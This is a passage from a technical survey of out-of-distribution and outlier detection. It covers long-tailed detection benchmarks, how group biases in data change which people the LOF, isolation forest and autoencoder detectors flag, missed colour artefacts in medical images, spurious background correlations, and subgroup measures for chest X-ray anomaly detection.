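*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) examines how to estimate such shares from unlabelled inputs and reweight a classifier's probabilities to match. Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*, add a new class that appears only after deployment and estimate its share too. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (2025) takes a statistical approach to the same problem. All three assume that each known class looks the same as it did in training, so a new camera could make the estimates wrong. *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* (2025) addresses detection when the distribution of the known classes changes.

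### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* (Feng, Ge and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that chooses training outliers resembling head classes, tail classes or neither, and adjusts how strongly it separates each class from those outliers. On ImageNet-LT, the method reached an AUROC of 0.789, compared with 0.758 for ImOOD, but it still flagged 73% of ID images when set to catch 95% of OOD images. On CIFAR10-LT, it reached 0.935, about the same as COCL with ImOOD.

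The comparison with ImOOD is uncertain because results for the same method vary widely between papers. For fine-tuning a network to give outliers high energy, Wang and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.648 on ImageNet-LT, Miao and colleagues report 0.694, and Feng and colleagues report 0.756. That range is larger than most of the improvements claimed for new methods.

Feng and colleagues also found that SOFL, a 2020 method not designed for imbalance, had an AUROC of 0.762 on ImageNet-LT, higher than COCL (0.721) and PASCL (0.686). But SOFL classified only 39% of ID images correctly, compared with 43% for COCL and 45% for PASCL. *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) identifies this as a common trade-off, in which better detection comes with less accurate classification.

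Udayangani, Dolatabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection*, start with a network pretrained on ImageNet and refine each image's features using other images with similar features. They report an FPR95 12.6 percentage points lower than the previous best on CIFAR10-LT and 8.5 points lower on CIFAR100-LT. Accuracy on tail classes rose by 10.6 and 13.0 points, respectively. Pretraining uses extra images, which a developer working on a rare disease may not have. The method also links test images to one another, so a patient's score could depend on which other patients' images are in the batch.

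Medical images are a harder test. In *MARVEL*, Anudeep and Sundaresan (2026) made long-tailed training sets from photographs of retinas, skin lesions and bowel tissue, with 50 times as many images in the most common class as in the rarest. Their method combines three classifiers that adjust for class frequency in different ways with a fourth that only separates ID images from outliers. The table gives AUROCs for the skin-lesion network.

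| Method | Unseen types of lesion | Smartphone photographs of skin lesions | Everyday photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCL | 0.447 | 0.940 | 0.986 |
| COCL | 0.492 | 0.912 | 1.000 |
| MARVEL | 0.540 | 0.988 | 1.000 |

MARVEL detected everyday photographs perfectly but was barely better than guessing at detecting new types of lesion. When it accepted 95% of ID images, it also accepted 94.7% of the unseen lesions. It did somewhat better on new classes of retinal disease (0.599) and bowel tissue (0.692). All the methods used everyday ImageNet photographs as outliers in training, which may have taught them to detect a different kind of image but not an unfamiliar disease. The smartphone column is also a doubtful measure of success, because many of those photographs show diseases the network was trained on.

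The skin-lesion result may be partly due to a labelling problem. Anudeep and Sundaresan list melanoma among both the known and the unseen classes, and don't list squamous-cell carcinoma in either. This could be a misprint. But if melanomas really were in both groups, the test penalised detectors for treating as known a disease they had trained on, and the AUROCs for unseen lesions are too low.

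## How biases in the data change which group is flagged

Some detectors flag a group with little data too often, while others miss the members they should flag. Which error occurs depends on how the detector treats sparse data, and three popular designs treat it differently. All three work without class labels, so an organisation can run them over a whole database to look for fraud or other risks. An outlier here is a person the detector should flag, and everyone else counts as normal.

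### How the three detectors work

The local outlier factor (LOF) compares the density of the data around a point with the density around its neighbours. Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues designed it in *LOF* (2000) for data in which some clusters are denser than others. Their example has a sparse cluster of 400 points, a dense cluster of 100, and a stray point just outside the dense one. If members of the sparse cluster lie farther from their nearest neighbours than the stray point lies from the dense cluster, any single distance threshold that flags the stray point also flags members of the sparse cluster.

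LOF has one main setting, the number of neighbours k, and works in four steps:

1. Find the point's k nearest neighbours.
2. Measure the distance to each neighbour, or use the distance from that neighbour to its own k-th neighbour if that is larger. This smooths out chance differences between points that lie close together.
3. Divide 1 by the average of these distances to get the point's density.
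4. Divide the average density of the neighbours by the point's own density to get the score.

Suppose these distances average 1 in a dense cluster and 5 in a sparse one. A stray point 5 units from the dense cluster has a density of 1/5, and its neighbours have a density of 1, so its score is 5. An ordinary member of the sparse cluster also has a density of 1/5, but so do its neighbours, so its score is 1. A threshold on raw neighbour distance would flag both points or neither.

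Most detectors build a description of normal data and flag whatever does not fit it, as Hîji points out in *Anomaly Detection*. Isolation forest skips the description. It picks a feature at random, cuts the data at a random value of that feature, and repeats this within each part until every point is alone. These cuts form a tree, and with the usual settings the method grows 100 trees, each from a random sample of 256 points. A strange point usually takes few cuts to isolate. If h is the average number of cuts for a point and c(n) is the average for a sample of n points, the score is

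2^(−h / c(n))

For 256 points, c(n) is about 10.2. A point that takes 4 cuts scores 0.76, and one that takes 12 scores 0.44. *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the method is less sensitive than nearest-neighbour detection to anomalies in the middle of the data. It may therefore flag a small group that lies between two larger ones less often than a small group at the edge.

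An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each input x into a short code and then tries to rebuild it. If x̂ is the rebuilt version, the score is the reconstruction error

‖x − x̂‖²

Training minimises the average error over the whole data set, so the network learns to rebuild common patterns well and rare ones badly.

### A simulation with known biases

Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024), in *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*, tested how flaws in the data affect these designs. They used simulated people because nobody knows exactly which biases a real data set contains. They began with two groups, a and b, of 1,000 people each, and made either 5% or 10% of each group outliers.

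Every person had 15 features. Five were proxies, which reveal a person's group but have nothing to do with risk. They averaged 5 in group a and 20 in group b, with a standard deviation of 1. Another five were incriminating features, the only ones in which outliers differed from normal people, who averaged 0 on them. The last five were random noise. In one version of the data, the outliers formed a cluster that averaged 3 on the incriminating features, like a ring of fraudsters who all use the same trick. In the other, they were scattered, with unusually large variation in some of those features.

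Ding and colleagues then added one bias at a time to group b:

- **Fewer members:** they deleted each member with a probability between 1% and 80%.
- **Fewer recorded outliers:** they deleted only outliers, with the same probabilities.
- **Noisier features:** they increased the variance of the proxies and the incriminating features.
- **Misreported membership:** between 5% and 40% of members took some of their proxy values from group a.

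They tested the three basic designs and the detector from *FairOD* (2020), an autoencoder whose training penalises differences between groups. The table shows the direction of the main results, which are for clustered outliers unless marked otherwise.

| Bias in group b | LOF | Isolation forest | Autoencoder | FairOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer members | fewer flags in b, more false alarms in a | many more false alarms in b | more false alarms in b | little change |
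| Fewer recorded outliers | more misses in a, lower precision in b | lower precision in b | lower precision in b | lower precision in b |
| Noisier features, clustered outliers | little change | little change | little change | little change |
| Noisier features, scattered outliers | more errors in b | more errors in b | more errors in b | more errors in b |
| Misreported membership | many more false alarms in b | slightly more false alarms in b | more false alarms in b | more false alarms in b |

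Each detector flagged exactly as many people as there were true outliers, so for every outlier it missed, it flagged a normal person instead. If group a has 100 outliers and group b has 20, a detector that misses 15 of those in b still flags 120 people, at least 15 of whom are normal. In this way, LOF's failure to find outliers in group b led to more false alarms in group a.

### When one group shrinks

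Isolation forest flagged the shrunken group far too often, and its overall accuracy fell more than that of any other detector. It over-flags the group because its formula gives higher scores to people who take fewer cuts to isolate. If group b has only 200 members left, a sample of 256 people contains about 213 from group a and 43 from group b. If the first cut separates the groups, isolating a member of group a takes about 9.9 more cuts, but isolating a member of group b takes only 6.7, because there are fewer people to separate them from. The average scores are about 0.48 for group a and 0.59 for group b, although nobody in group b has done anything unusual.

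The autoencoder made the same kind of error for a different reason. With 1,000 people in group a and 200 in group b, reducing each person's reconstruction error by 0.1 in group a lowers the average error as much as reducing it by 0.5 in group b. Training therefore favors accurate reconstruction of group a. The gap between the groups was smaller than with isolation forest.

LOF erred in the opposite direction. As group b became sparser, its normal members lay farther from one another, so the gap between them and the cluster of outliers no longer stood out. Statisticians call this masking. It also happens whenever k is no larger than the number of outliers in the cluster, because each outlier's neighbours are then other outliers, which gives it a score of about 1.

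Ding and colleagues support these explanations with two propositions. Both concern clustered outliers and assume that groups a and b have the same outlier rate and lie far apart. The typical distance between members of the same cluster is d in group a and D in group b, with D > d because group b is sparser. The distance between outliers and normal members is Δ in both groups.

Proposition 1 is about LOF. It also assumes that the groups are equally large and that k exceeds m, the number of outliers in each group. In simplified form, the expected scores of the outliers are

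group a: m/k + (1 − m/k) Δ/d

group b: m/k + (1 − m/k) Δ/D

The score is higher in group a because d is smaller than D. With m = 100, k = 240, Δ = 6 and d = 2, an outlier in group a scores 2.17. An outlier in group b scores 1.29 if D is 4. If D is 6, it scores 1 and looks entirely normal.

In the shrinking experiment, group b lost outliers as well as normal members, so this proposition does not quite describe it. LOF detects a smaller cluster of outliers more easily, because more of each outlier's k neighbours are then normal people. If D is 2.5, an outlier in group b scores 1.82 when the group has 100 outliers, but 2.28 when it has 20, which is higher than an outlier's score in group a. Shrinking a group therefore has two opposing effects on LOF, and in the experiment the loss of density had the larger effect.

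Proposition 2 is about isolation forest. If R is the full range of a feature, the chance that a random cut in that feature separates two outliers is

D/R in group b > d/R in group a

The same inequality holds for two normal members, so the trees isolate everyone in group b sooner. The chance that a cut falls between the outliers and the normal members is Δ/R in both groups. One such cut can split off a cluster of outliers, so the detector can still find some of the outliers in group a.

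Ding and colleagues add that the difference between D/R and d/R grows when the trees use more features, but their proof is faulty. For h features, they compare (D/R)^h with (d/R)^h. With D = 4, d = 2 and R = 20, the difference shrinks from 0.10 for one feature to 0.03 for two. Each cut also uses only one feature, so the chance that a cut separates two people is an average over the features, not a product. The result for a single feature does not depend on this step.

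### Missing outliers and noisy records

Deleting outliers only from group b made LOF worse at finding clustered outliers in group a. The formula behind Proposition 1 also explains this. Ding and colleagues used k = 160 when group b had 20 outliers left and group a still had 100. If Δ is three times d in both groups, the formula gives outliers a score of 2.75 in group b and 1.75 in group a.

Precision, the share of flags that are correct, fell in group b for all four detectors. Ding and colleagues count this as unfairness, but much of the drop could come from outliers being rarer in that group, which lowers precision even when a detector treats both groups identically. For example, if a detector catches 80% of outliers and raises false alarms on 2% of the 900 normal people in each group, its precision is 82% in a group with 100 outliers and 47% in a group with 20. The low precision still matters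 to whoever acts on the flags, because more than half of the people they investigate in the second group will be normal.

Noisier features made detection much worse only when outliers were scattered. Scattered outliers stand out because their values vary more than usual, and noise makes normal people's values vary more too. If a feature follows a bell curve and its variance quadruples, the share of normal people more than three of the original standard deviations from the average rises from 0.3% to 13%. All four detectors raised more false alarms in group b and missed more of its outliers.

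The detectors' robustness to noise when outliers are clustered is weaker evidence than it looks. Ding and colleagues moved the cluster's average from 3 to 10 to keep outliers and normal people apart after adding noise, and this made the outliers much easier to find.

They also raised the incriminating features of everyone in group b by a fixed amount, to imitate records that systematically overstate a group's risk, such as arrest counts for Black Americans. This change had no effect on any detector. The finding depends on proxies that put the two groups 15 standard deviations apart, so that a detector in effect scores each group separately. Real proxies, such as income, overlap heavily between groups. If a detector compared members of both groups directly, inflated arrest counts could easily make members of one group look like outliers.

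### Misreported membership and small communities

People may hide their origins because they fear discrimination. In the simulation, members of group b who hid their origins replaced a random selection of their five proxy values with values from group a. There are 31 possible selections. If all are equally likely and 40% of the group misreports, those 400 people split into 31 clusters of about 13 each.

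In all of these tests with clustered outliers, Ding and colleagues set k to 240. A person in a cluster of 13 therefore had at least 227 neighbours in other, distant clusters, which gave them a high LOF score. At the higher levels of misreporting, LOF stopped flagging anyone in group a. This is because, if 20% of group b misreports, those 200 people can take up all 200 flags. Only about 20 of them would be outliers, so about nine in ten flags would be wrong.

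LOF can detect a cluster of 100 fraudsters only if k is more than 100, but then it also gives high scores to any isolated community of 100 ordinary people. With m = 100, the formula above gives both clusters the same score. Ding and colleagues prove that members of a normal subgroup can even score higher than true outliers if the subgroup is smaller than the cluster of outliers. For example, with k = 240 and Δ/d = 3, normal members of a cluster of 13 score 2.89, while outliers in a cluster of 100 score 2.17.

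Isolation forest did better because only a third of its cuts use proxies, so cuts on the incriminating features could still separate the true outliers. The autoencoder had to learn many new combinations of proxy values and reconstructed them poorly. FairOD kept the groups' flag rates and detection rates closer together, but it still raised more false alarms in group b. Equal flag rates don't rule this out, since most flags can be right in one group and wrong in the other.

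### Tuning with the answers known

Ding and colleagues used the true labels to tune LOF and the autoencoder for the best overall AUROC on each data set, so that poor settings could not explain the differences between groups. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of each bias, but an investigator searching for unknown fraudsters has no such labels.

The difference between the groups depends on the choice of k. In 13 of the 14 clustered data sets from which people had been deleted, the reported k is exactly 40 more than the total number of true outliers. The alarm threshold was also based on the number of true outliers. An investigator who guessed k = 20 would give clustered outliers in both groups scores near 1. The difference between the groups would largely disappear, but only because LOF would miss nearly all the outliers. With scattered outliers, the best k under misreporting was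 only 10 or 20, and LOF's overall performance fell less than with clustered ones.

The simulation can therefore show how a bias interacts with a detector, but an investigator can't use the results to predict the size or even the direction of a gap in a real database. Real data sets can also contain several biases at once, and their clusters are less regular.

### Whether better data is the remedy

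Ding and colleagues conclude that data problems only partly explain unfair flags. A detector receives only numbers, so it flags a group's records the same way whether they vary because of faulty instruments or because the group's members really differ. In 2011, for example, Google and Facebook tried to block users with uncommon names because they assumed the names were fake. Ding and colleagues note that such a policy could discriminate against people with African first names, which vary a lot. Broad categories such as "Asian" or "Hispanic" likewise contain many distinct populations, which can form small clusters even when no one misreports anything.

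Ding and colleagues tested this argument for outlier rates. They gave the two groups different outlier rates from the start, kept the total number of outliers constant, and got results similar to those from deleting outliers. They also suggest that some groups may naturally commit more of certain crimes, in which case unequal flag rates could be appropriate. However, developers often have to estimate such rates from past arrests, which Ding and colleagues give as an example of biased measurement.

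Better data can remove unfairness caused by bad data, but not a difference that really exists in the population. In the simulation, the groups had equal sizes and outlier rates before Ding and colleagues deleted anyone, so restoring the deleted people would remove the gap that the deletion had caused. The study also provides one clear case of unfairness without faulty data, which is enough to refute the claim that faulty data are always to blame. It can't show how much of the unfairness in real systems comes from faulty data.

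Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a data problem. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) analyses systems that raise more false alerts as they record more attributes of each person. In its example, a group with a 2% exposure rate reaches a critical rate of false alerts at 350 attributes, while one with a 0.5% rate reaches it only at 1,400. The paper attributes such disparities to uneven data collection rather than to biased algorithms or training data. Someone who thinks better data is the remedy could accept the calculation and reply that uneven collection is what needs fixing.

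More data can also help when a detector will judge new inputs, a situation that the simulation leaves out. Ding and colleagues ran each detector on the same people it had learned from, as an investigator does when searching a finished database. If a group makes up 1% of that database because it makes up 1% of the population, there is nobody to add. A hospital that trains a detector and then applies it to new patients can collect extra training examples from a group, even if that group is a small share of the population. Ding and colleagues argue that it is unclear how anyone should modify unbiased data, but this objection is weaker for a detector like the hospital's.

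Another remedy is to remove the proxies from the detector's features. Random deletions left the incriminating and irrelevant features with the same distribution in both groups, so a detector that used only those ten features would have had the same expected false-alarm rate in each. The same is true of misreporting, which changed only the proxies. Removing them would not have fixed the noisy records, because the noise also affected the incriminating features. In practice, it is hard to remove every proxy, and some features both reveal a person's group and help to assess risk.

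Experiments on real photographs also suggest that a shortage of data is only part of the explanation. *Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection* (Livanos and Davidson, 2024) tests an autoencoder and Deep SVDD, a detector that learns to map all examples close to one central point, on two collections of faces. On celebrity portraits, the autoencoder flagged people with beards at more than three times the rate of everyone else, while Deep SVDD's ratio was 1.27. On the other collection, the autoencoder's ratio was 1.06. Changing either the detector or the data therefore removed most of the gap.

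Livanos and Davidson then compared four possible causes over 111 labels, such as "beard" and "eyeglasses". Unequal flag rates correlated least with the size of the group and most with how badly an autoencoder reconstructed it. The strong correlation follows almost by definition for the autoencoder, because it flags people based on reconstruction error. The weak correlation with group size is more informative, although size could still have a large effect for a few very small groups.

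LOF's tendency to overlook a shrunken group may not hold for real images either. *FairNet* (2025) uses LOF on a network's features to find minority-group members in celebrity portraits without group labels. LOF flagged 74.2% of the minority-group images and 7.71% of the others. This is closer to the simulated result for misreported membership than to the one for a shrunken group, possibly because the minority forms several small clusters in the network's features.

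Developers who do collect more data need to check what they are adding. *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2021) warns that labelled anomalies often differ from the ones a detector will meet in use, and that training on them can introduce a harmful bias. If past investigations concentrated on one group, for example, the confirmed fraud cases will mostly show how members of that group commit fraud, and a detector trained on those cases could miss the methods that other people use.

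## Artefacts and backgrounds that detectors overlook

A detector that relies on a classifier's features can miss a strange object that barely changes those features. It can also accept an image with no known object if the background usually appeared with a known class in training.

### Red ink and black ink

Doctors sometimes draw on the skin beside a lesion or photograph it next to a colour chart. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, trained networks on 25,266 images without ink, rulers or charts to classify skin lesions as malignant or benign. They then tested whether detectors flagged images with ink or charts. The Mahalanobis score's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink, which resembles the reddish-brown lesions, than for black ink.

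This is surprising because near-OOD inputs are usually harder to detect. The paper's title refers to a psychology experiment in which people counted basketball passes between players in white shirts. Many failed to notice a person in a black gorilla suit walking through the game.

Anthony and colleagues labelled 11,355 images by artefact colour and tested 40 detectors on seven benchmarks, using 3,795 settings in all. The table gives AUROCs for three of the detectors on the skin images.

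| Detector | Red ink | Green, purple or black ink | Red, orange or yellow charts | Green, blue, black or grey charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.770 | 0.636 | 0.967 | 0.954 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.857 | 0.701 | 0.913 | 0.906 |
| Softmax | 0.698 | 0.687 | 0.575 | 0.554 |

For 17 detectors that use a network's internal features, AUROC averaged over ink and charts was 7.1 percentage points lower when the artefact's colour was unlike the lesion's. For 13 detectors that use the network's outputs or last layer of features, the drop was 1.5 points. Softmax even beat Mahalanobis on green, purple and black ink.

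The large difference for ink is uncertain because only 22 images had red ink alone, which gives the Mahalanobis AUROC a 95% margin of error of about 12 points either way. Anthony and colleagues repeated the test with 25 networks and found a highly significant difference between red and green ink, but they tested all 25 on the same 22 red-ink images. The chart comparison uses far more images, 947 with lesion-like colours and 1,186 with other colours, and its Mahalanobis gap is only 1.3 points.

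They also chose each detector's best setting separately for each kind of artefact, which a clinic could not do. For the Mahalanobis score, the main setting is the network layer that supplies the features. With features from some layers, red ink was no easier to detect than purple or black ink.

Ink and charts are forms of covariate shift, but this classifier performed poorly on images containing them. Its accuracy was about 20 points lower on images with purple ink and 9 points lower on those with black ink, so flagging these images would have prevented errors.

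### Recoloured charts and darkened hearts

Red charts might be easier to detect for reasons unrelated to colour, such as their shape or the clinic that used them. To test this, Anthony and colleagues recoloured the charts while keeping their texture. When they turned the red, orange and yellow charts black, the Mahalanobis AUROC fell from 0.967 to 0.938. When they gave the other charts the average colour of a lesion, the AUROC for those charts rose from 0.954 to 0.961, a change small enough to be due to chance.

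The swap shows that colour matters, but black could be hard to detect simply because skin images often contain dark hairs and shadows. To address this, Anthony and colleagues changed what networks learn to look for in chest X-rays. They trained networks to recognise an enlarged heart, which appears as a bright region. One set learned from the original X-rays and another from copies with the heart's brightness reduced to a third. They then added small squares of varying brightness to the test images, each covering 1% of the image.

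For networks trained on bright hearts, the Mahalanobis AUROC was 6.31% lower for the darkest squares than for the brightest. For networks trained on darkened hearts, it was 4.28% lower for the brightest squares than for the darkest. This reversal is stronger evidence than the ink results that the region a network learns to use affects which artefacts a detector finds.

Tests on photographs of pills and metal nuts mostly agreed, but used only 6 to 12 images of each ink colour. The two ink colours on the nuts were also almost equally far from the colour of the metal, and the paper is inconsistent about which one counts as similar.

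### Why a large colour change can count for little

Lesions vary a lot in colour, so the network's features vary a lot in the directions that respond to colour. The Mahalanobis score gives high-variance directions less weight. Anthony and colleagues use the term "nuisance subspace" for the directions that respond to an artefact's colour.

Suppose a network has two independent features, colour and texture, both centred on 0 for ID images. The standard deviation is 5 for colour and 1 for texture. The last row of the table gives the thresholds that accept 95% of ID images.

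| Input | Colour, texture | Ordinary distance from centre | Mahalanobis score | Score from texture alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red ink | (2, 3) | 3.6 | 9.16 | 9.00 |
| Black ink | (5, 2.2) | 5.5 | 5.84 | 4.84 |
| Black ink with normal texture | (12, 0) | 12.0 | 5.76 | 0 |
| Threshold | | | 5.99 | 3.84 |

Black ink lies farther from the centre than red ink, but its colour adds only 5²/25 = 1 to its score, so the detector misses it. If the developer removes the colour feature, the threshold falls by more than the score does, and the detector flags the black ink, but only because the ink also has an unusual texture. The detector misses the input in the third row either way, and removing colour makes that input look perfectly ordinary.

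In the real networks, the directions that best separated lesion-like artefact colours from other colours did tend to have high variance, with a rank correlation of 0.47 in one layer of a ResNet-18. This helps explain why an unusual colour adds little to the score, but not why red ink should differ more from ID images in the other directions, as it does in the example. One possibility is that features trained to describe lesions respond more strongly to marks that look like lesions.

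### Varying the colours or removing them

Anthony and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, colour jitter, randomly changes the brightness, contrast and saturation of training images. The second removes the five directions that best separate the two groups of artefact colours. They chose these directions using the charts and tested the result on ink. The table gives AUROCs for the Mahalanobis score.

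| Treatment | Red ink | Green, purple or black ink | Gap | Change in classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.770 | 0.636 | 0.133 | – |
| Light jitter | 0.856 | 0.709 | 0.146 | −0.1 points |
| Heavy jitter | 0.873 | 0.752 | 0.122 | −5.5 points |
| Five directions removed | 0.775 | 0.758 | 0.017 | none |

They conclude that removing directions is the more consistent remedy, which is right if the aim is to close the gap. But a clinic that wants to catch as much ink as possible might prefer light jitter, which improved detection of every colour with almost no loss of accuracy. Jitter did not suit every detector, though, and heavy jitter lowered softmax's AUROC for red ink from 0.698 to 0.584.

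Removing directions can also make detection worse. Removing five worked best of the four numbers tried on the ink images, while removing ten lowered the AUROC to 0.537 for red ink and 0.594 for the other colours. One detector, XOOD-M, got worse on both groups even with five removed. The developer needs example artefacts labelled by colour to find the directions, but the success on ink suggests that these examples can differ from the artefacts that appear when the detector is used.

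Another option is a detector that does not use the classifier's features. One such detector adds noise to each image and measures how well a diffusion model reconstructs it. It showed practically no colour gap on the skin images, but took 4.8 seconds per image, compared with 0.012 for Mahalanobis.

These results concern artefacts, not groups of people. Anthony and colleagues did not compare patients by skin tone, so their results cannot show whether a detector misses more artefacts on darker or lighter skin.

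### When the background predicts the label

A spurious correlation is a link between a label and something irrelevant to it, such as the water behind most photographs of ducks. In *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Ming, Yin and Li (2021) made the first systematic study of its effect on detectors. They call an input spurious OOD if it has a familiar background but no known object, like a boat on a lake for a classifier of birds. An input is non-spurious OOD if both the object and the background are unfamiliar, like an indoor photograph of a cat.

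The Waterbirds data set consists of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto photographs of water or land. One study varied the share of training birds on the matching background and tested the energy score on landscapes without birds. The table gives the miss rates (FPR95).

| Birds on the matching background | Landscapes without birds | General scenes (iSUN) | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 20% | 15% |
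| 70% | 74% | 43% | 26% |
| 90% | 74% | 57% | 44% |

The detector already missed 60% of the empty landscapes when the background was uncorrelated with the bird, so correlation caused only part of the problem. The increase to 74% could be chance, since the miss rate varied between the four training runs with a standard deviation of about 12 points. The increase for general scenes is much clearer, so a spurious correlation can also weaken detection of images that do not share the training backgrounds.

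The network did use the background as a shortcut. It classified 94% of the empty water scenes as waterbirds and 81% of the empty land scenes as landbirds. Ming and colleagues also prove that such images can get any level of confidence short of certainty. Suppose that the two classes are equally common, and a classifier combines the background cues into one number s with weight β. If an image has no other information about the class, its probability of being a waterbird is

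1 / (1 + exp(−2βs))

With β = 1, this is 50% for a neutral background (s = 0) and 98% for a watery one with s = 2. Training on several environments may not prevent this, because some combination of background cues may predict the label equally well in all of them. The theorem applies to scores based on confidence. It proves that such inputs exist, but not how common they are.

Feature distances helped much more with unfamiliar backgrounds than with familiar ones. With 70% of birds on the matching background, the Mahalanobis score missed 0.8% of the non-spurious images, while softmax missed 48%. On empty landscapes, the Mahalanobis score missed 69% and softmax missed 75%.

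These results seem to conflict with those for ink. Red ink was easier to detect when it resembled what the network relies on, but an empty lake was harder to detect for the same reason. A likely explanation is that ink adds something to an image that already contains a lesion, pushing the image's features beyond their usual range, whereas the lake supplies one of the network's usual cues.

### Separate averages for unusual combinations

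A spurious correlation can also cause false alarms on ID images that break it, such as a landbird on water. Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, designed a detector called SPROD for this problem. It needs no background labels and works in four steps:

1. Scale each training image's features to length 1 and average them within each class. These averages are called prototypes.
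2. Assign every training image to the nearest prototype, and split each class into images assigned correctly and images mistaken for each other class. The mistakes probably share a background with the wrong class.
3. Average each of these groups, move every image to the nearest group average within its own class, and average again.
4. Score a new image by its distance to the nearest group average.

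Their Waterbirds training set had 997 landbirds on land and 111 on water, and 369 waterbirds on land and 3,318 on water. Suppose one feature represents the bird (−1 for a landbird, 1 for a waterbird and 0 for no bird) and another represents the background (−1.5 for land and 1.5 for water). Ignoring the scaling to length 1, the average is (−1, −1.2) for landbirds and (1, 1.2) for waterbirds.

| Image | Distance to nearest class average | Distance to nearest group average |
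|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 0.30 | 0 |
| Landbird on water | 2.02 | 0 |
| Water without a bird | 1.04 | 1.00 |

With one average per class, the landbird on water looks stranger than the empty water, so any threshold that flags the empty water also flags the bird. The landbird on water is also closer to the waterbird average than to the landbird average, so step 2 puts it in a separate group. With group averages, a threshold of 0.5 would sort all three images correctly.

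Zohrabi and colleagues compared SPROD with 11 other detectors on five data sets, using a ResNet-50 without retraining it. The table gives AUROCs for spurious OOD images.

| Data set | What the label goes with | SPROD | Nearest neighbours | Best of 11 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | background | 0.988 | 0.986 | 0.986 |
| UrbanCars | background and a nearby object | 0.974 | 0.911 | 0.918 |
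| Animals MetaCoCo | background | 0.821 | 0.797 | 0.819 |
| Spurious ImageNet | objects such as bird feeders | 0.853 | 0.774 | 0.852 |
| CelebA | gender | 0.616 | 0.545 | 0.578 |

SPROD averaged an AUROC of 0.850 and an FPR95 of 49.1%, compared with 0.803 and 58.4% for nearest neighbours. It was consistently good, but it clearly beat the best rival only on UrbanCars and CelebA. A variant that grouped the images by k-means clustering had an average AUROC of 0.842, so exactly how the groups are formed seems to matter little.

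Much of the success on Waterbirds came from the pretrained network's features, since ordinary neighbour distance did almost as well as SPROD. Retraining the network on Waterbirds generally made detection worse, and ImOOD, which retrains it, reached only 0.833. ImageNet includes many kinds of bird, so a network pretrained on it already has features that distinguish a bird from an empty lake. A developer working with an unusual kind of medical scan may not have a network pretrained on similar images.

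Zohrabi and colleagues also reduced the training data until each minority combination of class and background had only a few images. Both SPROD and nearest neighbours still detected OOD images well. However, the results do not include separate flag rates for each combination, so they do not show whether new landbirds on water get fewer false alarms. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) describes a different procedure, which searches training data for images that break a correlation. On Waterbirds, it flagged about 70% of the images in the minority combinations and at most 7.3% of those in the others.

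### Bald men and hair colour

CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, is the only dataset of people used in the experiments on spurious correlation. Ming and colleagues trained a network to distinguish grey hair from other colours, using portraits in which 83% of the grey-haired people were men. Their OOD inputs were portraits of bald men, who have no hair colour to classify. The network labelled 86.5% of these men grey-haired, and the energy score failed to flag 71% of them as OOD, compared with 14% of images of scenes and house numbers.

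Zohrabi and colleagues used blond hair, which was more common among the women. SPROD missed 93.7% of bald men at the FPR95 threshold, and every other detector missed more. Errors in CelebA's labels may partly explain these high miss rates. A network pretrained on ImageNet may also lack features that describe hair on a face.

These miss rates don't establish that the detectors perform worse on men than on women. Bald men are harder to detect than house numbers partly because the training images are all faces too. A fairer comparison would include women whose hair is not visible, such as women wearing headscarves. In the second experiment, the in-distribution group most at risk of false alarms is blond men, who make up only 296 of the 2,770 blond portraits in the most strongly correlated training set. Neither paper reports how often its detectors flag people with the less common combinations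 of gender and hair colour.

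## Group gaps in real data and attempts to close them

Two large medical-imaging studies compared how detectors perform on healthy men and women, and on healthy people of different ages. The experiments on celebrity portraits did not measure this.

### Chest X-rays

Meissen, Breuer and colleagues (2024), in *(Predictable) performance bias in unsupervised anomaly detection*, used three public collections of chest X-rays from Boston, Bethesda and Stanford, totalling about 700,000 images. They trained their detectors only on X-rays whose reports mentioned no disease, then tested how well the detectors flagged diseased ones. The main detector was an autoencoder that rebuilds an image's features instead of its pixels.

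They compared women with men, people aged up to 31 with people aged 61 or over, and, in the Boston collection only, Black with white patients. For each pair, they varied one group's share of the training set from 0% to 100% while keeping the total number of images fixed. The test set had equal numbers of images from each group, and half of its images showed disease. They trained 1,560 models in all.

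A clinic would normally apply one threshold to everybody, so Meissen and colleagues wanted a measure that compares the groups on a common scale. Their subgroup AUROC for a group s is

sAUROC(s) = ∫₀¹ TPR_P(FPR_s⁻¹(x)) dx

Here TPR_P is the share of all diseased images that the detector flags at a given threshold, and FPR_s is the share of group s's healthy images that it flags at that threshold. The result is the chance that a random diseased image, from any patient, gets a higher anomaly score than a random healthy image from group s.

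In an invented example, two equally large groups have scores that follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and group B's average score is one point higher than group A's.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, healthy images | 0 | 1 |
| Average score, diseased images | 2 | 3 |
| Ordinary AUROC within the group | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Subgroup AUROC | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| False alarms at a shared threshold of 1.64 | 5% | 26% |
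| Misses at the same threshold | 36% | 9% |

Subgroup AUROC reflects group B's extra false alarms, which ordinary AUROC hides. But it doesn't reflect the detector's far higher rate of missed disease in group A, because it compares each group's healthy images with the same set of diseased images. Meissen and colleagues describe their results as better detection of disease in men than in women, but the measure supports only the narrower claim that the detector generally gave healthy men's X-rays lower anomaly scores than healthy women's.

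### The fairness laws

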